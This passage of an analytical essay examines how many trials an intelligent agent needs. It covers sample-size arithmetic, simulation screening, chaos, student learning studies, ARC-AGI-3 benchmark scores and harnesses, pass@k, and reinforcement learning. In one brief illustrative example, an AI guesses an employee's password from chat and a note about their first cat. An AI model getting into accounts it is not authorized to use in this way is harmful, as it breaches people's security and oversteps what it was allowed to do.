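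A better prior still helps here. An agent that knows that the code starts with the postcode needs about 500 guesses. Intelligence saves no guesses only if the owner picked the code at random and left no trace of it.

The agent can also look for a test that gives partial feedback. If the lock is old and clicks whenever a digit is right, the agent can find the digits one by one, in about 44 tries on average. A search for a useful chemical gives similar feedback if a compound that is partly right works a little, but not if near misses show no effect. Yudkowsky's side tends to assume that such feedback will be available, while his critics tend to assume that it won't. Whether it is available depends on the problem, though an intelligent agent is more likely to notice it if it is.

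### Comparing averages and finding the best option

A lot of research compares averages rather than picking an answer from a list. A study might test, for example, whether patients do better on one treatment than on another. By the usual rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

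For a medium effect of d = 0.5, this comes to 64 people per group. For a small effect of d = 0.2, it is 400 per group, or 800 in all. An effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of people.

An intelligent agent can reduce these numbers by picking a treatment that works better. Going from d = 0.2 to d = 0.5 cuts the total from 800 people to 128. It can also use medical records to predict how each patient would have done without the treatment, and subtract that prediction from the patient's result. If the predictions explain half of the variance between patients, the study needs half as many people, and if they explain 90%, it needs a tenth. The agent can't predict the rest of the variance, so only more patients will average it out. But the patients can all start at once, so a study of 800 may take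 little longer than a study of 128 if there are enough hospitals to treat them.

Finding the best of several noisy options takes more work. The agent has to test every option often enough to rule out that it is the best, and the closer an option is to the leader, the more tests this takes. If the noise is bell-shaped and the method must be right 95% of the time for any set of options, an option that trails the leader by d standard deviations of the noise needs at least about 5.3/d² tests on average. The leader needs at least as many tests as the minimum for its closest rival.

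Suppose there are ten options, with one rival 0.2 standard deviations behind the leader and the other eight a full standard deviation behind. The leader and the rival need about 133 tests each and the other eight need about five each, which makes 307. An expert who could rule out those eight in advance would save only 42 tests. The options that are easiest to reject by thinking often also take the fewest tests to reject, so good judgement may save less than one would expect. But knowing when a difference is too small to matter is also a kind of intelligence. The top two options are nearly equally good, so an agent that would be happy with either could skip most of the 307 tests.

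### Computing instead of testing

All of this assumes unlimited computation. titotal accepts that an AI could draw conclusions from the same information far faster than people did, but drawing conclusions takes computation, sometimes an impossible amount.

The physicist's example is the band gap, a range of energies that the electrons in a material can't have, which helps to determine the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. In theory a single equation gives the answer. But for a salt crystal with 28 electrons, on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, merely writing down the state of the electrons takes about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. LDA, a quick one, treats the electrons as an even soup, while GW describes more accurately how they affect each other. If a supercomputer with 128 cores needs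 one minute for 100 electrons with LDA, the times grow roughly like this:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even GW isn't very accurate. In a 2006 comparison, LDA often got the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more, and the full version of GW was still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. The physicist concludes that no current method can guarantee an answer within 1% for an arbitrary material.

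This is good evidence against the assumption that a superintelligence could calculate whatever it wanted. It is weaker evidence that it couldn't, because the running times are for two particular methods and nobody has shown that there is no better approximation. Quantum computers might also help with this type of problem.

More importantly, an agent often doesn't need an exact answer. Physicists who want a material with certain properties start with a rough simulation that removes perhaps 90% of the candidates, test the rest with a more demanding one, and make only the last few in the laboratory. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidates would work. Making them in random order would take 91 attempts on average to find one that works. If a rough simulation passes 100 candidates, including eight of the good ones, the average falls to about 11. If a second simulation passes ten of those, including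 six good ones, it falls to 1.6. The first simulation wrongly rejects a fifth of the good materials and the second rejects a quarter of those left, but together they cut the average number of laboratory attempts by 98%.

Screening works this well because any of the ten good materials will do, and because the second simulation can catch what the first one missed. If only one material in the thousand worked, the same two simulations would reject it 40% of the time, and the laboratory would then test ten useless candidates. An AI is therefore much better off when it needs something good enough than when it has to find the only right answer.

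Computation also can't supply missing facts about a particular case. The band gap of a real piece of silicon depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, so a perfect solution of the equation for pure silicon would still give the wrong figure. The physicist makes the same point with an AI that chats with an employee for a week and then has one try at guessing the employee's password, which has up to ten letters and digits. Ten characters allow about 4 × 10¹⁵ passwords, but people like words and names, so the AI can do much better than chance. To improve further, it would have to estimate how likely the employee was to type each message given each possible password. That requires a detailed model of the employee's mind and of whatever else happened that day, and the extra information soon becomes negligible.

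If the AI then finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and a stranger named the cat, the chat is useless but the note helps a great deal. There are perhaps a few hundred common cat names, so the AI would probably get in with a few hundred guesses and fail with only one. Reasoning would reduce the candidates from quadrillions to hundreds, but the AI would still need trials to find the right name.

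### Systems that nobody can predict for long

Calculation can't predict some systems far ahead, even when their equations are simple. Heninger and Johnson (2023) base their argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on chaos, the property that small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. Weather simulations are useful for about ten days, after which a guess based on historical records for the same place is more accurate.

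*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through a simpler case, in which a ball bounces without friction between three disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres and is at least 5 centimetres from the others. Because the disks are round, two balls on slightly different paths bounce off at different angles, and each bounce multiplies the gap between their paths by at least five. If a player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, her uncertainty after 12 bounces is 2.4 centimetres, and she can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents her from knowing the starting position much more precisely.

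She therefore loses at least 2.3 bits of information about the ball's position with each bounce. Measuring that position a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom instead of a tenth of a millimetre, lets her predict only eight or nine more bounces. After that she has to look at the ball again, and that look is an irreducible trial because the answer isn't in any data she has.

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, attributes a broader form of this argument to Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016). As he summarizes it, more intelligence brings little benefit past a certain point, because the world is so unpredictable that considering all the possibilities would take exponentially more resources. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but replies that people may be nowhere near them. He cites the superforecasters, the best participants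 in a large forecasting tournament about world events, whose predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than the other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. This shows that most people are not at the limit, though it doesn't show how far away the limit is.

Heninger also admits that good pinball players hardly need to predict the chaotic part of the game. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that bring it back. Commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argue that an intelligent agent would choose plans that don't depend on things it can't predict, a reply Sokolsky also got. One adds that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because an agent that understands the system can use tiny pushes to get large effects later.

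Another commenter agrees, but only if the agent keeps intervening, since a chaotic system deviates from the plan once the agent loses contact with it. To steer such a system, the agent has to repeatedly observe and adjust it, perhaps thousands of times a second, and each observation is a trial. An intelligent agent might therefore master a chaotic system very quickly by running far more trials than a person would.

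## What human learning shows about intelligence and practice

If greater intelligence brings an agent closer to the minimum number of attempts a problem requires, the effect should appear in records of how people practice, since people differ in ability. These records are hard to interpret because more able people also tend to know more before they start. A student who needs only three exercises may learn quickly or may have already known much of the material.

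### Starting point and learning rate

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, tried to separate these explanations. They analysed 1.3 million answers that nearly 7,000 students gave in tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. The 27 datasets covered maths, science and language from elementary school to college. Students could learn from lectures or readings first. They then practised with software that gave further instruction when they made mistakes, so each exercise counts as a trial.

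The researchers estimated each student's accuracy on the first exercise and improvement with each further one. They measured both in log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Students got about 65% of first exercises right, which is 0.62 log odds, and typically gained about 0.1 per exercise. Reaching 80%, or 1.39 log odds, therefore takes seven or eight exercises.

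Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* how far students differ from that average. A student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needs about 13 exercises to reach 80%, and one at the 75th percentile needs about 4. For learning rate, students at the same percentiles need 8 and 7 exercises. Learning rates varied about seven times as widely across skills as across students. By the same arithmetic, an average student might need five exercises for one of the quicker skills and over twenty for one of the slower ones.

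But the estimated learning rate depends on how long each student practised. Many tutoring programs move a student on once she has mastered a skill, while a struggling student may continue for hundreds of exercises. Improvement usually slows with practice, so a straight line fitted to 300 exercises is flatter than one fitted to the first ten. In one dataset, 16% of the practice sequences contain 80% of the answers.

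Lee and colleagues refitted the model using only each student's first ten exercises on each skill. The spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rate rose by a median of 118% across the 20 datasets they could use. Putting the new figures into the same calculation gives roughly these numbers of exercises to reach 80%:

| How the two students differ | Original model | First ten exercises only |
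|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | 4 against 13 | 3 against 9 |
| Learning rate | 7 against 8 | 5 against 9 |

The right-hand column is rough because it combines medians from different datasets. Learning rate matters more there than in the original model, but still less than starting knowledge. Lee and colleagues don't claim that their version is correct, and they leave open how much students really differ.

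Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found the same pattern among over 15,000 students, but they used the same model on the same kind of data, so their result has the same weakness. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, which draws on over 612,000 student interactions with a college chemistry course, reports that learning rate hardly depended on how well students had prepared in maths, which is evidence about preparation rather than ability.

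Another objection, from Justin Skycak's blog post *Critique of Paper*, is that the model leaves out everything students learn from the instruction before the exercises. Suppose two students hear the same lecture and only one understands it. She will need far fewer exercises, but the model will count her as having started higher rather than as having learned faster. This matters a lot here because a very intelligent agent is supposed to be good at getting an answer from an explanation without having to try things.

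### Studies that measured intelligence

In *Ability and Nonability Predictors of Real-World Skill Acquisition*, Meinz, Hambrick and colleagues (2023) taught 79 college students a seven-step method for solving a Rubik's Cube. None had more than a few hours' experience with the cube, so their prior knowledge hardly differed. Everyone watched the same instructional videos, practised for as long as they liked and then tried to complete each step on six scrambled cubes. The session lasted up to six hours, and participants completed an average of 2.6 of the seven steps.

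Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.59 with how far, how fast and how accurately people solved the cube. It explained 30% to 35% of the differences in their performance. Working memory, personality and perseverance added almost nothing to that explanation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen participants would be better at the cube about 69% of the time.

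Meinz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which beginners learned two simple piano pieces, and general intelligence explained 21% of the differences among them. Among people who already play chess or make music, the correlation between cognitive ability and skill is only about 0.25. This may be because people who do badly tend to give up, which leaves a less varied group, or because years of practice come to matter more than ability.

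Intelligence clearly helps beginners, but the cube study doesn't show how many attempts it saves. Meinz and colleagues measured how long people took and how many pieces they placed correctly, and people could practise freely before each test. Some of the weaker participants might have caught up with more practice. Two of the three intelligence tests also involved rotating or folding shapes mentally, which is close to what solving the cube requires.

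These results are compatible with those of Koedinger and colleagues. An intelligent participant may have learned more from the videos, which would appear in the student model as a better start. The cube steps also build on each other, so someone who is slow at the second step has less time for the third. Thirty-nine participants had to stop because they couldn't complete a step on any of the six cubes.

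The online tutors also do part of the learner's work. Paulo Carvalho, one of the researchers, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that these systems create favourable conditions, in which students answer questions and get immediate feedback. When software picks the exercises and explains the mistakes, an able student has little chance to benefit from choosing better trials or working out what went wrong. The cube learners, by contrast, had a video, which couldn't give feedback on their errors.

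In both studies, somebody already knew the answer and had designed a way to teach it. A researcher with a new problem has even less help and has to decide what to try. If intelligence saves trials mainly by improving that decision, studies of students will underestimate the saving, but they can't show that intelligence works this way.

### What a player already knows

People often need few attempts at a new task because much of it isn't new to them. In an unfamiliar video game, for example, they expect to climb ladders and avoid spikes. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much this knowledge helps. They made versions of a simple game that hid different types of visual information, and compared how quickly people solved each one.

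Altering the game's picture so that players could no longer use some of this knowledge raised the playing time from about 2 minutes to over 20. Very general expectations were critical, such as that objects matter and that things which look alike behave alike. The players' intelligence hadn't changed, so the tenfold difference in time came from the knowledge they brought with them. The number of attempts may have risen by less, because a confused player may also move more slowly.

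Such knowledge is a good prior, like knowing that the eight-digit code starts with a postcode. The people who set the human baselines in ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar games, also have this advantage.

A teenager learning to drive also benefits from earlier experience. The popular comparison between her few dozen hours of practice and the vastly greater amount a self-driving system needs is misleading largely because it leaves that experience out. By the age of 17 she has been awake for about 90,000 hours. She has learned to judge distances, steer a bicycle and guess what a pedestrian will do next, and she has watched other people drive. Fifty hours of lessons add less than 0.1% to that experience. *Testing the skill-based approach* is based on a similar psychological theory about much simpler tasks, which is that people learn a new one quickly because they can reuse skills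 from earlier ones.

A fair comparison would set the teenager's whole life against the machine's whole training, or her lessons against the extra training that an experienced machine needs for a new task. It would also have to choose a unit for measuring practice, such as hours or trials. If she corrects the steering or the speed every five seconds and sees what happens, she makes 36,000 trials in fifty hours.

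The comparison still has some value. A dog that had spent its life riding in cars would never learn to drive. People need intelligence to apply their experience of bicycles and pavements to driving. An AI system that applied its experience better than people do would need fewer trials in an unfamiliar task, but it would still need some relevant experience.

### Human designers and natural selection

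Some people cite evolution to argue that AI smarter than humans would need far fewer attempts than humans do. Natural selection works by trial and error on a huge scale, and in billions of years it has not produced an internal combustion engine or a computer processor. People designed both with a tiny fraction of the trials. Someone who had seen only evolution might have guessed that a processor would take an impossible number of attempts. On this argument, it may be just as wrong to guess that an AI will need about as many attempts as people do.

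This is better evidence than the space probes that the number of trials doesn't depend only on the problem. Evolution varies designs without regard to what will work, and each failure provides little information beyond the fact that an organism left fewer descendants. An engineer can tell why an engine overheated and change the part responsible, and she can reject most bad designs before building anything.

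The gain from evolution to human engineers is weaker evidence about how much further greater intelligence could reduce the number of attempts. Suppose that a random change improves a design one time in a million, while an engineer's change improves it one time in ten. Replacing evolution with the engineer cuts the average number of trials per improvement from a million to ten, a factor of 100,000. A perfect designer would cut it from ten to one, which is useful but a much smaller reduction. Greater intelligence can reduce trials most where people still go through thousands of candidates for each success.

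The comparison also undercounts the attempts behind the engineer's design. She learned from books that record centuries of other people's failed machines, and those failures aren't included in her total. The products differ too. Engineers build engines, while evolution produced animals that grow from a single cell and repair their own wounds, which engineers have not yet matched in any number of attempts. Without a task that both have done to the same standard, nobody can calculate how many trials human intelligence saved.

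### Knowledge that groups build up

The opposite argument usually comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Dwarkesh Patel raises it in *AI 2027*, a podcast interview with Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario. A clever European who arrives in an unfamiliar country can starve while surrounded by food, because he doesn't know what is safe to eat or how to get it. The people who live there know because their ancestors spent a very long time trying things and passing on the results. On this view, people owe their success mostly to experiment and communication, and much less to individual intelligence.

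Alexander calls this an unfair comparison, since Aboriginal Australians had a head start of about 50,000 years. A team of ethnobotanists (scientists who study how people use plants) could work out which Australian plants are edible in far less time. He expects a superintelligence to start behind the locals too, but to catch up quickly because it would learn more from each example and could divide the work among many copies of itself.

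He is probably right about the ethnobotanists. But they would bring chemistry, laboratory equipment and knowledge of related plants, all of which other people acquired by trial and error. The ethnobotanists may be no more intelligent than the people who first settled Australia. Their speed would show that good methods and a large stock of knowledge reduce the number of trials needed, which Henrich's side could accept.

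An AI with many copies could avoid a great deal of repeated failure by sharing results, even if no single copy were more intelligent than a person. If a hundred explorers who never meet each have to test the same twenty plants, they make 2,000 trials between them. If they share every result immediately, they need only twenty. Copies would save more trials in fields where people keep their failures to themselves than in fields where people already publish their results.

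How well the starving explorer represents an AI system depends on whether the knowledge it needs exists and has been written down. An AI that has read most of what people have written is more like an explorer who arrives with a library. It will do well where the locals wrote down what they know, and badly where the knowledge exists only as habit and skill. If nobody has answered a question, the AI can't get the answer from other people.

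Patel and his guests also discuss how quickly somebody could start an industrial revolution in ancient Rome. Patel would rather send back people who know roughly what happened, from steam engines to railways, than a superintelligence that knows nothing about it. Kokotajlo prefers the superintelligence. He thinks it could work out much of the general direction for itself, and that a mind that "needs less doing" to learn the same amount has a big advantage when practice is the bottleneck. He says he doesn't know whether the superintelligence would take 200 years or 20, instead of about 2,000.

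Both sides in this exchange expect trials to continue. Kokotajlo says his scenario includes plenty of learning by doing, in many laboratories and factories at once. He expects AI systems to need about one year to build a robot economy that can run without people, while Patel's guess is about ten. Alexander suggests that people now do roughly half their development work by simulation and half by testing, and that AI systems might move to 90% simulation and 10% testing. If total work stayed the same, that would cut real tests by four-fifths. He offers this as an illustration of how fast progress could look, and he gives only about a 20% chance that progress will be as fast as in the scenario.

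### How far the comparison with people goes

The figures for students suggest that starting with a little more knowledge can save more attempts than learning twice as fast. A student who starts at 65% and gains 0.1 log odds per exercise needs about eight exercises to reach 80%. Doubling her learning rate cuts this to four. Starting at 75% instead, with the original learning rate, cuts it to three.

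The order reverses for a student who starts with very little knowledge. A student who gets 10% of answers right would need about 36 exercises. Starting at 20% would reduce this to 28, but doubling the learning rate would reduce it to 18. These figures are only illustrative, because Koedinger and colleagues fitted their model to ordinary coursework, and its straight line may not hold at such low starting scores.

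An AI system working on something close to its training data resembles the student who starts at 65%. It is reasonable to expect such a system to need few attempts, and the altered video game makes a tenfold saving from prior knowledge believable. Research on a new problem is more like starting at 10%, where the speed of learning matters most. Studies of people provide little evidence about that speed, since even for schoolwork Lee and colleagues could not settle how much learning rates differ.

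People also span a narrow range of intelligence, and their brains work in much the same way. Even if they all learn at similar rates, an AI system built differently could learn much faster or much more slowly. The cube study suggests that more intelligence would help, but its correlations apply to college students, so forecasters can't use them to estimate whether a superhuman system would need half as many attempts or a hundredth as many. The number of attempts AI systems need on problems they have never seen is better evidence for that.

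## How many attempts present AI systems need

To learn to write well, AI systems read far more text than a person could, but the best of them now win unfamiliar computer games in fewer moves than most people need. They may solve a hard research problem on the first try, or need more tries than anyone has yet funded. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities: training examples, actions in a new environment, and tries at a task.

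A developer needs to gather the training examples only once, and every later user benefits from them, but each new problem requires new actions and attempts. So a system that needed a hundred thousand childhoods' worth of text to train won't necessarily need a hundred thousand times as many experiments as a scientist. Similarly, a system that makes a few clever moves in a game may have needed a lot of data to learn to play.

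### Examples in training

By the usual estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 language model, Llama 3, on over 15 trillion tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. That is roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the model also learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages. The child can also see and touch what people are talking about. A fairer comparison trains the model on about as many words as a child hears and tests it only on language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition of this kind, in which teams trained models on at most 100 million words. The winning models beat some that had trained on trillions of words, at least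 on the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding.

Those models couldn't have written a research paper, but their results suggest that much of the usual need for text comes from the training method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which studies how to train a model when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They reused the same 200 million tokens many times, took stronger measures against memorisation, and combined several larger models. They estimate that this approach, taken to its limit, would need about a fifth as much data as a standard method to get the same result.

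That supports the idea that a better learner needs fewer examples. However, people found the better methods by running many experiments, and the training runs in those experiments offset some of the saving in examples.

### What one training attempt can teach

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person judges the result, and the training reinforces whatever led to success. If the result is judged only as pass or fail, an attempt with success probability p supplies at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

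| Chance of success | Most bits per attempt | Fewest attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |

A weak learner learns little from most attempts because it almost always fails, and those failures are predictable. Its successes are informative, but at a 1% success rate they come only about once every hundred attempts. A learner that succeeds half the time can therefore learn up to 12 times as much per attempt. This is one way greater ability could reduce the number of attempts needed to improve further.

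Common training methods make this worse for the weak learner. They give the model several tries at the same problem and train it on the differences between the good tries and the bad ones. With 16 tries at a 1% success rate, all 16 fail 85% of the time, leaving no difference to learn from.

The advantage disappears again once the learner gets too good. At a 99% success rate an attempt supplies only 0.08 bits, the same as at 1%, so developers have to keep finding harder tasks. They can also collect more information from each attempt than whether it passed or failed. A programming task with twenty separate tests could in principle supply up to 20 bits per attempt, much like the old lock that clicks at each correct digit.

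A model gets much more feedback per token from reading text than from attempting tasks. When it reads, it gets feedback on every token, and a token to which it gave a probability of one in eight supplies three bits. An attempt of 10,000 tokens that ends in a single pass-or-fail verdict supplies at most one bit. That bit may be more useful, because it concerns whether the model can do the task rather than which word comes next, but getting it takes a lot of computing.

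### Actions in an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of games that provide the best measurements of how quickly a finished system learns something new. Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

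The foundation defines intelligence as efficiency, meaning that a more intelligent system reaches its goal with fewer resources. Those resources could include data, time, computing and risk, but the test measures only action efficiency, the number of actions a player needs in an environment it has never seen. Reasoning and tool calls that don't affect the game aren't counted, so each action is one trial.

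For each level, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a fairly good human player needed and a is the number the agent needed. Suppose the human took 20 actions and the agent took 40. Then h/a is 0.5, and the agent scores 0.25, or 25%. If it took 100 actions it would score 4%. The foundation stops an agent that reaches five times the human number, so a slower agent scores nothing on that level. (The 1.15 limits the reward for beating the human. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, applies that limit after squaring instead of before, which changes the result only for agents that do better than the human.)

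The human figure comes from members of the public playing for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. But h for a level is based only on the people who completed that level, so the agent is compared with the more successful players.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human on every level scores 25%. One that matches the human on the first two levels but doesn't solve the third scores 20%. These scores are close even though the second agent may never finish the game, so a total score can't be converted into a number of actions.

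### The scores in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the games that ARC Prize keeps back for testing, at 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, stayed below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

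The Standard harness treats every company's model the same way, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a December news article, gives the most recent scores, but they need confirmation from the foundation's own figures.

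| Model | Reported in | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Astra's efficiency is more informative than its score. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model works out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games.

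This is good evidence that an AI system can need fewer trials than people on a problem that is new to it, but it can't show that more *intelligent* systems need fewer, because the test defines intelligence as needing fewer trials. The large improvement of general-purpose models on the test within six months is the useful finding, assuming they had no special preparation.

Developers may still have prepared their models for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* says that leading models had probably trained on large numbers of puzzles resembling the foundation's two earlier tests, either by accident or on purpose. One of Google's models, for example, used the correct colour code for those puzzles without being told it. The foundation doesn't report anything similar for Astra. But a model trained on thousands of similar games would need few actions in the test because it had already made its mistakes in training.

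Part of the improvement also came from memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. An agent that forgets why it ruled something out may have to try it again, however well it reasons about the current move.

The model still mattered a great deal. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A widely shared comparison set Sol's 7.8% against Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's scores tripled when the company let it keep its reasoning and compress its history. Tripling 7.8% would give about 23%, so better memory alone doesn't explain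 Astra's 99.9%.

A system that takes few actions can also be expensive to run. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 for each one they completed. Paying twenty times as much to halve the number of trials might be worthwhile for a company running crash tests, but not where each trial costs a few cents.

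The games are also unusually favorable to a clever player, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, the result appears immediately, and every level has a definite solution. ARC Prize says that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

### Agents that write their own simulators

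Two papers from 2026 explain in more detail how an agent can save actions. In both, a language model writes programs about the game while it plays.

In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness runs the program against everything that has happened so far and lists the wrong predictions. Once the program correctly predicts that whole history, the agent uses it as a simulator to search for a plan without taking actions in the game. It then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

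With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, this raised the score on the 25 public games from 58.7% with an ordinary programming harness to 99.2%. The agent finished every game in fewer actions than the human baseline, and used 57% of the human total over all 183 levels. The model was the same in both cases, so the saving came from organising its knowledge better.

The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time and tested it on the ten games that take people the most actions, using the weaker Claude Opus 4.8:

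| Version of the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| No check against past results | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Stopping after a wrong prediction made the biggest difference. Without it, 58% of the agent's actions came after its plan had gone wrong. In one level, for example, the agent assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations, took 42 more actions after the first sign of a problem, and ran out of energy. In another level, searching inside the program cut the number of actions from 233 to 65.

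The weak point is that anyone can play and study the public games. The foundation considers them easier than the hidden ones and doesn't accept scores on them as a measure of progress. The method also depends on the games being predictable. When the rules never vary, one surprising result proves a program wrong, but in a chemistry laboratory a dirty test tube could cause one, so the chemist would have to repeat the test before changing her theory.

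Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, focuses on how information is presented to the model. In one trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the first level of a maze game as a table of 4,096 numbers and failed after using its full budget of 200 to 300 actions. Given a picture of the same maze, it needed 12 to 24 actions. When it could also write code, it needed six, compared with about ten for a person. A single trial is weak evidence for any particular ratio, but it shows that an agent can waste many actions finding out information its input already contained.

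The agent Sarbloh separates what it can calculate from what it has to guess. On 23 games that Banwait had held out during development, its statements about geometry, such as whether one place could be reached from another, were always right. Its guesses from a single image about what an object was for were right only 6% to 50% of the time. So it treats each guess as unconfirmed and looks for one action that would settle it. A better reasoner could choose that action well, but it still couldn't tell from one picture which of two similar squares the player controls.

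On the hidden games of the ARC Prize competition, where an agent has nine hours on one graphics processor and no internet access, Sarbloh scored 16.53%. An early version had scored at most 0.27%, after restarting levels over 350 times in ten games without completing one. The first milestone winner scored 1.21%. By December, Tufa Labs, which won the competition, had reached 72.56%, according to Faisal. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release about the runner-up, puts second place 1.4 points behind. Small systems on limited hardware caught up with Astra's Standard score within a few months, which makes it less likely that saving actions in these games requires exceptional general intelligence.

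### Tries per solved task

A system may also get several complete tries at the same task. Researchers then report pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k tries. Pass@1 is the share it solves in a single try.

A single-try score is a poor guide to what happens with more tries. Suppose three systems each solve 20% of a set of tasks on the first try, but have different chances on the individual tasks:

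| Chance of success per try | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 40% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The system in the top row solves about 89% of the tasks (1 − 0.8¹⁰) in ten tries. The system in the middle row can do only half of the tasks. It solves nearly all of that half in ten tries, and more tries add almost nothing. Someone who knew only the 20% success rate couldn't tell whether to pay for more tries or wait for a better model.

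Real systems usually fall between these cases. When OpenAI tested Codex, an early programming model, in 2021, it solved 28.8% of the problems in one try and about 70% within a hundred tries. If each try at each problem had a 28.8% chance of success, Codex would have solved about 74% in four tries.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős results from September 2026, in which Astra solved five of 68 open conjectures, are close to the bottom row. Researchers estimate pass@k from n runs with c successes as the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success. This is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. Astra solved Problem 1 in two of four runs, so its estimated chance of solving that problem is 50% with one run and 83% with two. Averaged over all 68 conjectures, the estimate is about 4.7% for one run and 7.4% for three.

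Astra failed all 172 runs on the 63 conjectures it never solved. If each run had had a 2% chance of success, all 172 would have failed about 3% of the time, so the average chance is probably lower. Even at 2%, Astra would need 35 runs for a 50% chance of solving a particular conjecture, which would cost about $40,000 at the average price of about $1,150 per run. These estimates are rough because the budgets and set-ups differed between runs.

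### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If a model's chance of success on a task rises from 1% to 50%, it needs two tries on average instead of a hundred. Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether reinforcement learning does anything more than reduce the number of tries in this way.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't give models new reasoning abilities. They compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better on a single try, but when both versions had enough tries, often dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more of the problems. On this view, the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but somewhat reduces the variety of its solutions.

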